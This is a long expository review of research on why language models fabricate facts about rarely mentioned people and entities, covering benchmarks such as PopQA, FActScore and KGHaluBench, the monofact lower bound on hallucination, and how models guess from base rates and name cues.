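To study rare entities in more detail, Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata. The questions cover 16 types of fact, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, and entities with a wide range of page views. The strongest of the ten models they tested, GPT-3 (davinci-003), correctly answered about 35 percent of all the questions and 19 percent of the 4,000 about the least popular entities.

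Popularity predicted accuracy for nearly every type of fact. The relationship was strong for directors but absent for countries, where accuracy was high at every level of popularity. A name often reveals the country, so a model can guess correctly without knowing the fact. For facts like these, accuracy overstates what the model knows and hides the effect of rarity.

Short questions allow one mistake at most, whereas a biography allows dozens. In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues asked models to write biographies of 183 people and had human annotators check each claim against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports:

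score = supported claims / all claims, averaged over the people for whom the model wrote a biography

ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent for the most frequently mentioned people to 16 percent for the rarest. The score also counts irrelevant claims against the model, so the other 84 percent of its claims about the rarest people were not necessarily all invented. The average excludes the people ChatGPT refused to write about, who made up about 14 percent of the sample. These refusals can't explain the drop, because InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that almost never refused, showed the same drop with rarity.

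PerplexityAI's score was also about half as high for the rarest people as for the most common, even though it searches the web before it answers. A system that can look things up should depend less on how often its training text mentions someone, so something else must contribute to the decline. Search may work less well for obscure people. The scoring may also be harsher on them, since a shorter Wikipedia page leaves more true claims unsupported. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and attributed three to annotation errors, typically because the information was missing from the person's own page. The same bias presumably exaggerates ChatGPT's decline somewhat, though it seems unlikely to explain a fall from 80 to 16 percent.

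Claims later in a biography were also less accurate than earlier ones. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because biographies begin with facts that appear often in the training text, such as nationality and profession, and because early mistakes lead to later ones. If the first explanation is right, how often a fact appears in the training text affects accuracy even among facts about the same person.

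### Court rank and prominent cases

Dahl and colleagues sampled 5,000 cases each from the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 more than 800,000 questions of fourteen types, from who wrote an opinion to what the case decided. On questions with a checkable answer, error rates ranged from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2 and were higher for lower courts.

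Part of this gradient arises because questions about lower courts have more possible answers. When asked which court decided a case, GPT-4 was wrong about none of the Supreme Court cases, 49 percent of appeals cases and 83 percent of district cases. But the prompt included the case's citation, which reveals the level of the court. That leaves one possible answer for a Supreme Court case, 13 for an appeals case and 94 for a district case, so random guessing would also produce more errors for the lower courts.

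The pattern is less clear for questions about who wrote an opinion. GPT-4 almost always answered them, and it was wrong for 80 percent of Supreme Court cases, 96 percent of appeals cases and 92 percent of district cases. Its error rate was clearly lowest for the Supreme Court, but it was slightly higher for the appeals courts than for the district courts below them.

On one task, the error rate showed the opposite trend. Dahl and colleagues gave models the name of a case and asked for its citation. They counted a refusal as a non-error, and GPT-4 refused far more often for lower courts. The table gives GPT-4's results when the prompt included worked examples. The last column is the share of answers that were wrong, excluding refusals.

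| Level of court | Wrong | Declined | Wrong when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 69% | 18% | 84% |
| Courts of appeals | 47% | 53% | 99% |
| District courts | 27% | 73% | 99.6% |

GPT-4 fabricated citations most often for the best-known court, even though it was also correct most often there. It almost never gave a correct citation for lower courts, but it fabricated them less often because it usually declined to answer. Dahl and colleagues report that refusals were rare on most of their other tasks, so this reversal is an exception, but it shows how much the fabrication rate can depend on whether the model declines.

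Comparing cases within a single court avoids some of these problems. Dahl and colleagues ranked Supreme Court cases by PageRank, which scores a case higher when many other cases cite it, especially highly cited ones. The models erred less often on more prominent cases. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, the error rate fell sharply above roughly the 90th percentile, but Llama 2 showed no such drop.

Errors were most common for the Court's oldest and newest cases and least common for cases from 1953 to 1969. Very recent cases have had little time to accumulate commentary, which may explain part of this pattern.

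Among the courts of appeals, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit (California and nearby states) and well on the Second (which includes New York), both of which are influential. But the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential of all. Dahl and colleagues call this finding counterintuitive and don't explain it. They didn't count mentions, and influence among lawyers isn't the same as frequency in web text, so the D.C. Circuit may be mentioned less often than its influence suggests. It could also be a real exception to the pattern that models fabricate more about entities they saw less often.

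The study also reports that, when asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, each model named a few justices far more often than they appear in the sample. Llama 2 named Joseph Story, a famous nineteenth-century justice, too often. PaLM 2 did the same with John McLean, who is better known for his dissents than for his majority opinions. The errors therefore didn't simply match the number of opinions each justice wrote.

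### Has scale removed the gradient?

The early studies disagreed about how much larger models would help. In PopQA, larger models were more accurate mainly on questions about entities with more than about 10,000 page views a month. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, accuracy was 15 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 16 percent for one with 20 billion and 19 percent for GPT-3. Accuracy therefore depended more on popularity in larger models, with a correlation of about 0.1 in one of the smallest models and about 0.4 in GPT-3.

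Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models did improve on rare facts, but slowly. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of its size. Extending that line, they estimated that a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match humans who could read the background text. That is over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. (Elsewhere the paper gives one quadrillion, or 10<sup>15</sup>, as an example of the scale required, so the estimate is loose.)

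Forecasts like this assume that only model size changes, but much else has changed too. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much a model knows about rarely mentioned entities. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, tested 25 models, including two of almost the same size, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. When the models attempted an answer, Llama missed the subject altogether 27 percent of the time and Qwen 55 percent.

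Recent results suggest that the best models can now recall facts about much more obscure subjects than earlier models could. The recall results of Calderon and colleagues imply that Gemini-3-Pro could directly recall more than half of the tested facts even from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages. This figure isn't comparable with GPT-3's 19 percent on PopQA, because the questions and the popularity bands differ. Recall is still more than 20 points lower for the least-viewed pages than for the most-viewed, and the test doesn't cover subjects too obscure for Wikipedia.

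It is harder to tell whether recent models also fabricate more about obscure subjects when they are free to decline. In *Beyond Questions*, precision rose with popularity for DeepSeek V3.2 but not for GPT-5.4.

KGHaluBench asks models about random entities from Wikidata. Each question requests a short overview that includes three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children, and the model is told to say so if it doesn't know the subject well enough. Robertson and colleagues report a correlation of −0.40 between a question's score and its estimated difficulty, but they don't report error rates by popularity. The difficulty estimate combines the entity's popularity with how hard the requested facts are, and the score gives partial credit for declining. The correlation is consistent with models fabricating more about less popular entities, but it can't show how much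 more, or whether the pattern holds for the strongest models.

The benchmark is more informative about the effect of declining to answer. It compares each response with the subject's Wikipedia description and counts a poor match as a hallucination about the whole entity. This automatic check agreed with human judges a little under 80 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion both matched the description on 38.8 percent of questions, so they seem to have learned about a similar number of subjects. Llama declined 31 percent of the questions and hallucinated on 30 percent, while Gemma declined fewer than 3 percent and hallucinated on 59 percent.

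GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini differ in a similar way. GPT-5 declined 10 percent of the questions and GPT-5 mini declined 50 percent. When they answered, both described the wrong thing about 8 percent of the time, which comes to about 7 percent of all questions for GPT-5 and 4 percent for GPT-5 mini. The smaller model fabricated less at this level because it attempted about half as many questions. Even when GPT-5 identified the subject correctly, its error rate on the requested facts was 24 percent, although the benchmark counts missing facts as errors along with invented ones.

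## How much fabrication follows from facts seen only once?

Some facts appear exactly once in a model's training text. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under certain assumptions, the share of training statements that give such facts sets a minimum on how often the model fabricates. The result holds for any learning algorithm, even if the training text is error-free. It builds on a much older method for estimating how much a sample has missed.

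### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a training text contains 10,000 statements of fact. Of these, 2,000 state facts that appear only once, and the other 8,000 state 1,000 facts eight times each. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next statement from the same source will contain a new fact. The estimate is the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, which here is 2,000 out of 10,000, or 20 percent.

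This works because a statement removed at random from the 10,000 can stand in for the next one. It gives a new fact only if none of the remaining 9,999 repeats it, which is true of 2,000 of the 10,000, so the chance is 20 percent. The real next statement follows 10,000 statements rather than 9,999, which makes almost no difference.

The method works however common or rare the individual facts are, as long as each statement is drawn independently from the same source. With 10,000 statements, the estimate is within about six percentage points of the true probability at 99 percent confidence.

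This share is the monofact rate. Its denominator is the number of statements, not the number of different facts. Two thirds of the 3,000 different facts in the example appear once, but the monofact rate is only 20 percent because most statements repeat a well-covered fact.

### The bound

Kalai and Vempala consider a large set of plausible statements, some true and some false. The training text contains only true ones. After training, the model produces statements without a prompt, and its fabrication rate is the probability that such a statement is false. With probability at least 1 − δ,

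fabrication rate ≥ MF − Mis − 3R/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

- MF is the monofact rate.
- Mis is the model's miscalibration, between 0 and 1.
- R is the ratio of true to false statements in the plausible set.
- n is the number of training statements.
- δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, for example 1 percent.

Calibration usually means that a forecaster's probabilities match what happens, so that it rains on 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. Here, the model is compared with the source of its training text. Suppose we group statements that the model gives about the same probability. A calibrated model produces statements from each group as often as new text from the source would. Miscalibration is roughly half the sum of the differences between these two frequencies across all groups.

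In the example with a monofact rate of 20 percent, if the model is perfectly calibrated, there are a million false statements for every true one, and δ is 1 percent, the last term is about 6 percentage points and the term with R is negligible. The model must therefore fabricate at least 14 percent of the time. With a million training statements and the same monofact rate, the minimum rises to 19 percent. For large training sets, the bound is therefore close to the monofact rate minus miscalibration.

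The bound can apply to each type of fact separately. Kalai and Vempala use the example of posts about what someone had for lunch, where and why. If half of these posts give a fact that appears only once, a calibrated model would have to invent about half of the lunches it describes. But even an uncited paper usually appears more than once, on its author's CV and in several indexes, so the theorem gives no reason for models to invent references. Kalai and Vempala suspect other causes, such as limited model capacity.

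### Why the bound holds

By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20 percent of future statements from the source will give facts that the training text lacks. A calibrated model has to match this, so it must give about 20 percent of its probability to statements it has never seen. (A group can contain both seen and unseen statements, which lets some of the probability shift to the seen ones. But unseen statements are so numerous that this shift is tiny.)

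Nearly all unseen statements are false, and the model cannot tell which ones are true. Suppose it produces 10,000 statements, of which 2,000 are unseen. If one in a million unseen statements is true, the expected number of true ones among the 2,000 is 0.002, so almost all of that 20 percent of the output is fabricated.

A model can avoid fabrication by repeating only what it has read, but it then gives no probability to new facts, which make up 20 percent of the source. Its miscalibration is therefore at least 20 percent, and the lower bound on its fabrication rate drops to zero. A model that matched the source exactly would be both calibrated and free of error, but no algorithm could find it from the training text, because which unseen statements are true can't be determined from that text.

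### The assumptions

Apart from calibration, the theorem needs the following:

- **Clean, stable text.** Each document contains at most one fact, every fact is true, and the documents are independent draws from a world that doesn't change.
- **Arbitrary facts.** The facts in the training text give no clue to the others. This excludes anything that follows from a rule, such as 17 < 252,395.
- **Many more false statements than true ones.** At 99 percent confidence, the term with R equals 300 divided by the number of false statements per true one. For birthdays, that is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, so the bound is uninformative.
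- **Regularity.** After training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

Real text violates all of these assumptions to some degree. Errors in the training text should lead to more fabrication than the bound requires. But Kalai and Vempala say that some violations might reduce fabrication, for example if models learn better from documents that contain several related facts.

### Questions and "I don't know"

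People usually ask a model about something specific, and the model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to cover such questions and refusals by relating the task of producing an answer to that of judging one.

In the judging task, half of the examples are valid answers from the training source and the other half are wrong answers picked at random from all the plausible ones. The task is to label each example as valid or not. Any language model can do this if we count an answer as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of plausible wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues proved that

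error rate of answers ≥ 2 × error rate of judgements − V/E − calibration gap

V is the largest number of valid answers to any question, and E is the smallest number of wrong ones. The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers above the cutoff and the total probability of those answers in the source.

The proof covers two kinds of misjudgement. If the model labels a wrong answer as valid, it gives that answer a fairly high probability and will sometimes produce it. If it labels the right answer as invalid, it gives that answer too little probability. A calibrated model has to spread the missing probability over other unlikely answers, nearly all of which are wrong.

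A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the training text doesn't mention someone's birthday, nothing distinguishes the right date from the wrong ones, so the model's judgements about whether a given date is right are no better than coin flips. Half of those judgements are wrong, and doubling that rate gives an error rate of about 100 percent for the dates the model offers. According to Kalai and colleagues, if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong just after pretraining.

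That figure leaves out the smaller terms, which matter when the training set is small. The table shows the minimum error rates at 99 percent confidence for a perfectly calibrated model and a monofact rate of 20 percent.

| Training statements | 2024 bound, a million false statements per true one | 2025 bound, birthdays |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14% | uninformative |
| 1 million | 19% | 8% |
| 100 million | 20% | 18% |

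The 20 percent figure also depends on users asking about each person in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. A user who asked only about people with few or no mentions should see a much higher error rate.

To allow for abstention, Kalai and colleagues count only questions that receive exactly one real answer in the training data, and divide by all examples, including those that say "I don't know". If the training data often declines to answer, a calibrated model will decline about as often. It has no reason to decline more than that, even about people it has never seen. (How developers grade models after pretraining is a separate influence on abstention.)

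### Is calibration a reasonable assumption?

A model can predict text well without being calibrated. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a model that outputs "yay" 99 percent of the time and an ordinary model's text otherwise. It fabricates less than 1 percent of the time, but its loss is at most 6.6 bits per document higher than the ordinary model's, which is small for a long document. So low loss alone doesn't force a model to fabricate.

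Kalai and colleagues reply that training is unlikely to stop at such a model. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all answers above the cutoff by some factor and rescale the rest to compensate. The calibration gap equals the slope of the loss as this factor changes. If the gap isn't zero, a small adjustment would lower the loss, so the model hasn't reached a minimum. The "yay" model could reduce its loss by outputting "yay" less often. The argument requires a model flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment, which seems likely for a large network.

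Checking whether a model is calibrated in the sense of the 2024 theorem is also hard, because that definition applies to facts rather than wordings, and a fact can be worded in very many ways. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the calculation is infeasible for many models. The 2025 version requires calibration at only one probability cutoff. An auditor could estimate the calibration gap by comparing the shares of training samples and generated samples to which the model assigns a probability above that cutoff, at least for facts with a fixed format, such as dates.

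The assumption of calibration is weakest for the chatbots that people use. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. The bound may therefore be a poor guide to how often a finished assistant fabricates. Kalai and colleagues agree that only models fresh from pretraining must fabricate. A system that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise said "I don't know" would never fabricate, though it would be badly calibrated.

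Miscalibration doesn't necessarily make a model more truthful. It lowers the guaranteed minimum rate of fabrication, but the actual rate can be anywhere above that minimum. The actual rate falls if the model moves probability from unseen statements to known facts or to "I don't know". But the small, miscalibrated network that Zucchet and colleagues trained was too confident in particular wrong answers about people it had never seen.

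### Varying the monofact rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theorem by controlling how often each fact appeared. They started with bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. Every training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, all from the film database IMDb. They repeated each fact a random number of times drawn from a Pareto distribution, which gives a few facts very many repetitions. Changing the distribution's shape changes how many facts appear only once.

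Each model trained on 10,000 statements and then generated 10,000 of its own. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent. Fabrication could stay below the monofact rate without violating the bound because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns treat the theorem as a qualitative guide and didn't try to fit exact coefficients, which varied a lot between models.

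One weakness of this design is that the number of different facts probably changed too. If the total is fixed at 10,000 statements and more of them are repetitions, the model has fewer facts to learn, which may account for some of the improvement at low monofact rates.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older transformers, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on biographies of invented people. The monofact rates ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. When the rate was lower, the models again fabricated less and also learned faster.

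### Upweighting some examples

Miao and Kearns gave some training examples extra weight to vary miscalibration while keeping the monofact rate fixed. In the bigram models, counting 312 of the 5,000 statements one extra time halved the fabrication rate in some cases. Doing the same for all 5,000 had no effect, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

In the best-known result, at a monofact rate of about 28 percent, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of T5-Small's training cut fabrication by roughly 40 percent. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased fabrication, while early repetition reduced it by 8 to 10 percent. GPT-2 has the same decoder-only design as most current chatbots, so its smaller improvement may better predict how they would respond.

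Miao and Kearns suggest that upweighting makes the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it produces them more often and produces facts it has barely learned less often. They warn that it may produce the repeated facts too readily.

The 40 percent reduction was in biographies that the model generated freely. The researchers also tested prompted recall, in which the model completed sentences such as "[Name]'s birthday is". After upweighting, the error rate on this test stayed about the same, while it kept falling slowly in the model without upweighting. So upweighting mainly changed which facts came up when the model could write about anyone. A user who asks about an obscure composer has already chosen the subject, so upweighting would probably help little.

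### Unseen statements that turn out to be true

A statement missing from the training text can still be true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that discoveries are such statements. Kalai and Vempala assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and that nearly all are false, and under those assumptions a model could almost never make a discovery.

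Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a set of promising candidates, each of which has a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data. Among the candidates a model produces, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). The model makes an average of one discovery per falsehood if every candidate has a 50 percent chance of being true, and one for every nine falsehoods if the chance is 10 percent.

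Two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, were fine-tuned on training sets with monofact rates from 0 to 100 percent. In one task, the model received chemical elements, target properties and a partial description of the crystal structure, and had to name the exact material. The test materials had entered the database after the date of the training data. Both models made more discoveries when the monofact rate was higher, both in this task and in a second one about editing DNA sequences. When gpt-oss-20b was tested on unseen materials from the same period as its training data, falsehoods increased along with discoveries.

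Two further experiments support the theory. In one, Uzunoglu and colleagues kept the number of different element sets at 5,000 per 10,000 examples, and discoveries still rose with the monofact rate, so the variety of the training data can't explain the whole effect. In the other, they trained for three or five passes over the data instead of one. Miscalibration grew with the monofact rate, and the link between monofacts and discoveries disappeared. In the materials task, however, a "monofact" is a set of elements that appears once, not a single statement, so the experiments test a looser version of the theorem.

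The same arithmetic applies to guesses about obscure people. If 30 percent of French composers were born in Paris, a model that guesses Paris whenever it doesn't know a French composer's birthplace will be right three times for every seven times it is wrong.

### The bound fixes the rate, not the content

Kalai and Vempala also describe a simple algorithm which shows that the bound could not be much higher in general. The algorithm memorises every fact in the training text. With a probability equal to the monofact rate, it outputs a statement chosen uniformly at random from all those it has not seen. Otherwise it repeats a fact it has seen. The algorithm is almost perfectly calibrated, and its fabrication rate is never above the monofact rate.

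If the statements were about birthplaces, this model would place an unknown French composer in Guéret as often as in Paris. Another model could fabricate at the same rate but give Paris far more often. The theorem allows both, so it supports the claim that rarely stated facts lead to fabrication but can't explain why invented details are typical of their kind.

The regularity assumption makes every unseen statement equally likely to be true, so no birthplace can be more common than any other. Kalai and Vempala offer a relaxed version in which the most likely unseen statement can be up to r times as likely as the average one, but this multiplies the term with R by r. With 800 possible birthplaces and a base rate of 30 percent for Paris, r is at least 240. At 99 percent confidence, the term comes to about 90, and anything above 1 makes the bound uninformative.

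Kalai and colleagues make a similar assumption, that each possible answer is equally likely to be the correct one. This fits birthdays, which are spread almost evenly across the year, better than birthplaces.

When base rates are uneven, guessing typical answers can bring the fabrication rate below the monofact rate. Suppose again that half of a group of composers were born in Paris, a quarter in Lyon and a quarter in Dijon. If a model doesn't know a composer's birthplace and samples from these base rates, it will be right 37.5 percent of the time (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²). If 20 percent of its statements are such guesses and the rest are right, its fabrication rate is 12.5 percent. If it always guesses Paris instead, the rate falls to 10 percent.

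## Are the invented details typical of the kind?

The monofact bound does not predict which details a model invents. If models fill gaps using base rates, their answers about unknown composers should name Paris at least as often as the biographies of real composers do. Some of those guesses will be right, and how many depends on the attribute.

### The chance that a guess is right

Let π_v be the base rate of value v. A model that samples from the base rates gives v with probability π_v, and a randomly chosen individual has that value with the same probability. The chance that the model is correct is therefore Σπ_v², summed over all values. If the model always gives the most common value, the chance is max π_v, which is at least as high.

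The table compares four attributes for a model with no information about the individual. The base rates for birthplace and occupation are made up.

| Attribute | Base rates | Right if it samples | Right if it always gives the commonest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 365 equally common dates | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Any attribute with two equally common values | 50% each | 50% | 50% |
| Birthplace | 30% Paris, 1% for each of 70 other towns | 9.7% | 30% |
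| Occupation | 90% politicians, 10% lawyers | 82% | 90% |

The model has equally little information in every row, yet its error rate ranges from 10 to 99.7 percent. A low error rate on an attribute may only mean that the attribute is easy to guess.

Results for BERT, an early Google model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides, fit this pattern. *LM-CORE* (Kaur, Bhatia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the smaller version of BERT gave the right birthplace for 15.5 percent of people and the right date of birth for 1.6 percent. The test allows only one-word answers, so "date" presumably means the year. The larger version did no better on dates. Rarity is an unlikely reason for the gap, because Wikipedia biographies usually open with the date of birth and BERT's training text included Wikipedia. Numbers may be harder to learn than place names, but birth years are also much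 harder to guess.

The same arithmetic creates a trap for anyone who tests the claim by collecting fabrications. Common values are right more often, so they drop out of a collection of errors more often. For a model that samples from the base rates, the share of wrong answers that give v is

π_v(1 − π_v) / (1 − Σπ_v²)

In the birthplace example, the model guesses Paris 30 percent of the time, but Paris makes up only 23 percent of its errors. A researcher who looked only at the errors would conclude that the model avoids the typical answer, so a fair test has to include the guesses that happened to be right.

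### Why invented people look too uniform

A model that always picks the most likely birthplace will say that every French composer it invents was born in Paris, although in the made-up example only 30 percent of real composers come from there. Each biography is believable on its own, but as a group they include far too many composers from Paris.

Most chatbots work somewhere between that extreme and plain sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours likely outputs. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the software squares them before rescaling, and Paris's share rises from 30 to 93 percent, because squaring shrinks 1 percent proportionally far more than 30 percent.

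Uniformity also increases when a model invents several attributes at once. Suppose 30 percent of composers were born in Paris, 30 percent studied at the Conservatoire and 30 percent wrote mainly operas. Suppose also that these are the most common birthplace, school and genre, and that the three are independent. A model that always chose the most likely value would give all three to every composer it invented, although only 2.7 percent of real composers would have all three.

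Post-training could narrow the range further, since it makes the outputs that graders prefer more likely. To measure that effect, a researcher would have to compare the same model before and after post-training at the same temperature, because a low temperature also narrows the range.

A model that uses name cues won't give Paris as everyone's birthplace, because the most likely birthplace changes with the name. But its answers will still be too uniform among people whose names give the same cue.

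### Answers that follow the question

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the most direct comparison of predicted values with true ones. The researchers tested BERT-large on LAMA, a benchmark that turns facts into sentences with a missing word, such as "Steve Jobs was born in ___". They then built a second test, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 types of fact but with every possible answer equally common. A model that recalled facts would spread its answers evenly on the new test.

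BERT's answers hardly changed. The table gives averages over the 41 types of fact.

| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose true answer is the commonest one | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Questions for which BERT gave its own favourite answer | 31.1% | 27.1% |
| Questions whose true answer is among the five commonest | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Questions for which BERT gave one of its five favourites | 57.9% | 52.2% |
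| Correct answers | 30.4% | 16.5% |

On LAMA, BERT gave its most frequent answer 31 percent of the time, while the most common true answer occurs 22 percent of the time. We would expect this excess uniformity from a model that picks the most likely value each time. On WIKI-UNI, BERT's most frequent answers were nearly the same, even though they were now rarely right.

Cao and colleagues also had BERT complete "___ was born in ___" with the subject hidden. For more than half of the types of fact, the resulting distribution of answers had a correlation above 0.6 with the answers BERT gave when it could see the subject. In what they call "guided guessing", the wording of the question supplies a distribution over answers, and the subject shifts it moderately.

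The wording of a prompt can affect accuracy more than its meaning does. When tested on where people worked, BERT got 11 percent of the answers right with the prompt "X used to work in Y" and 40 percent with "X was born in Y". The second prompt is about birthplace, but the places BERT associates with it happen to match the workplaces in the test. Worked examples in the prompt helped mainly by showing what type of answer was wanted. Among answers of that type, they moved the correct one up or down the ranking more or less at random.

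This is good evidence that BERT's answers cluster around a few common values, but it doesn't show how BERT answers about unknown subjects in particular, because both tests mix facts that BERT had learned with facts it hadn't. The subject also affects BERT's answers more than the phrase "guided guessing" might suggest. BERT got 16.5 percent of WIKI-UNI right, while a model that gave the same answer for every subject within each type of fact would get at most 1.7 percent.

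The details a model favours also needn't be typical of the kind. In an example from Kaur and colleagues, BERT completed "Phil Mogg is a member of" with "parliament". Mogg belongs to the rock band UFO. "Parliament" is a common continuation of "member of" but an odd one for a rock singer. If BERT had no information that Mogg was a musician, the narrowest kind it could identify was people described as members of something, and "parliament" is a reasonable answer for that kind. If it did have that information, the phrase "member of" overrode it.

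Larger chat models can also give answers that are too uniform. In tests by Dahl and colleagues, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 named a few justices too often, and these weren't simply the most prolific ones. A model's answers can therefore cluster on a few names without matching how often those names occur in reality.

### What a name gives away

A question about an obscure person usually contains only one piece of information about them, their name. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) asked BERT for the native language of five French-speaking actors. It answered French for Jean Marais, Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, English for Annick Alane and Albanian for Orane Demazis. Only the first answer is right, but most of the wrong ones are sensible guesses from the name.

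To find out how much such guesses contribute to BERT's score, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze removed questions whose answers could be guessed from a name. Their first filter deleted questions whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. For the second, they asked BERT which languages, cities or countries each part of a person's name is common in, and deleted the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three. The second filter removed more than half of the questions about native language and nationality.

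BERT's accuracy fell from 29.2 percent on all questions to 22.3 percent after the first filter and 20.2 percent after both. A control result makes it unlikely that the remaining questions were simply harder. In one variant of the model, Poerner and colleagues replaced the name with a vector derived from the entity's Wikipedia page and its links, and accuracy fell only from 29.1 to 28.2 percent.

Cues in a name make a model's guesses more accurate by narrowing down the kind of person or thing it refers to. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), the paper that introduced LAMA, gives BERT-large's top five guesses for the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti: Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna, all large Italian cities. Florence is correct, but BERT gave Rome the same score. BERT may have learned a little about Conti, or it may only have been listing cities that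 suit an Italian name.

Some correct answers can't have been recalled, at least not from text in the language of the question. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, searched the Wikipedia text used to train a multilingual version of BERT for facts the model got right in 53 languages. They counted a fact as present if its subject and its answer occurred in the same short passage. Many of the absent facts were easy to guess, such as that Sega owns Sega Sports R&D or that Go Hyeon-jeong's native language is Korean. Others were harder to guess, such as that the programme *Crime & Punishment* first aired on NBC, and the model probably learned these from text in another language. String matching will also miss some facts that the text states in other words, so it is uncertain how many of the correct answers were guesses.

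More recent models can infer a lot from a name. In *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, Inoshita (2026) had a language model pick a person's nationality from 99 countries, given only the name. Inoshita used two prompts, each asking for up to four famous people with the same or a similar name, and then took a vote on their nationalities. This method was right 81.7 percent of the time, much better than asking directly. If some of the test names belong to people the model had read about, part of that score comes from recall.

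A model might also borrow details, unprompted, from namesakes. If it averages over many of them, the details would match the base rates for that sort of name, but if one famous namesake dominates, the invented detail may be unusual for the kind.

### Telling guesses from recall

A correct answer doesn't show whether the model recalled it or guessed it. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRISM, a method that separates the two by sorting a model's predictions into four scenarios. These examples come from GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019.

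| Scenario | Beginning of the sentence | Prediction | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | "Nara also enjoyed success in" | the | The next word isn't a fact |
| Guesswork | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" | Russia | The prediction changes when the wording does |
| Heuristics recall | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" | Ukraine | The person doesn't exist, and the name suggests the answer |
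| Exact fact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" | Singapore | The answer is correct and stable, and no cue explains it |

Three criteria do the sorting:

1. The prediction must be of the right type, for example a place when the sentence asks for one. Otherwise it counts as generic language modelling.
2. The prediction must be stable. Saynova and colleagues put the same question in at least five different ways and call a prediction confident if it is among the model's top three for five or more of them. A prediction that turns up for only one wording counts as guesswork.
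3. A confident prediction counts as exact recall only if the subject is popular enough for the model to have memorised the fact (judged by Wikipedia page views), the answer is correct and no surface cue points to it.

The method looks for three kinds of cue. The first is overlap between the subject and the answer. The second is the name cue, which it detects much as Poerner and colleagues did. The third is prompt bias. If the model also predicts Canada after "He has a citizenship of", the phrase alone may explain why it predicts Canada for a particular person.

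To study heuristics recall, Saynova and colleagues used made-up names, so that the training text would contain no facts about the subjects. An online generator produced 1,000 fantasy names and 200 names each in German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese styles, along with invented towns, companies, bands and publications. The researchers removed any name that matched a real entry in Wikidata. GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models still made thousands of confident predictions about these subjects. GPT-2 XL predicted that Hirashima Hideyoshi was a citizen of Japan, Balo Windhair a citizen of Canada and Olre Hellspirit a native of Hell.

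These results support the second claim for subjects with a frequency of zero, where it should be strongest. The predictions were stable and followed from the name or the phrase. But Saynova and colleagues kept only predictions with exactly one detectable cue, so we can't tell from the dataset what share of all predictions such cues explain.

They also examined 1,771 confident predictions by GPT-2 XL for which their filters had found no cue. Most concerned capital cities, birthplaces and citizenship, where the filters had probably missed a link between the sound of a name and a country. A few seemed to be borrowed from a famous namesake. GPT-2 XL gave Nina Schopenhauer's field as philosophy and Roch Chagnon's as anthropology, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. Philosophy isn't a typical occupation for people with German names, so these details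 fit a particular person rather than a type of person.

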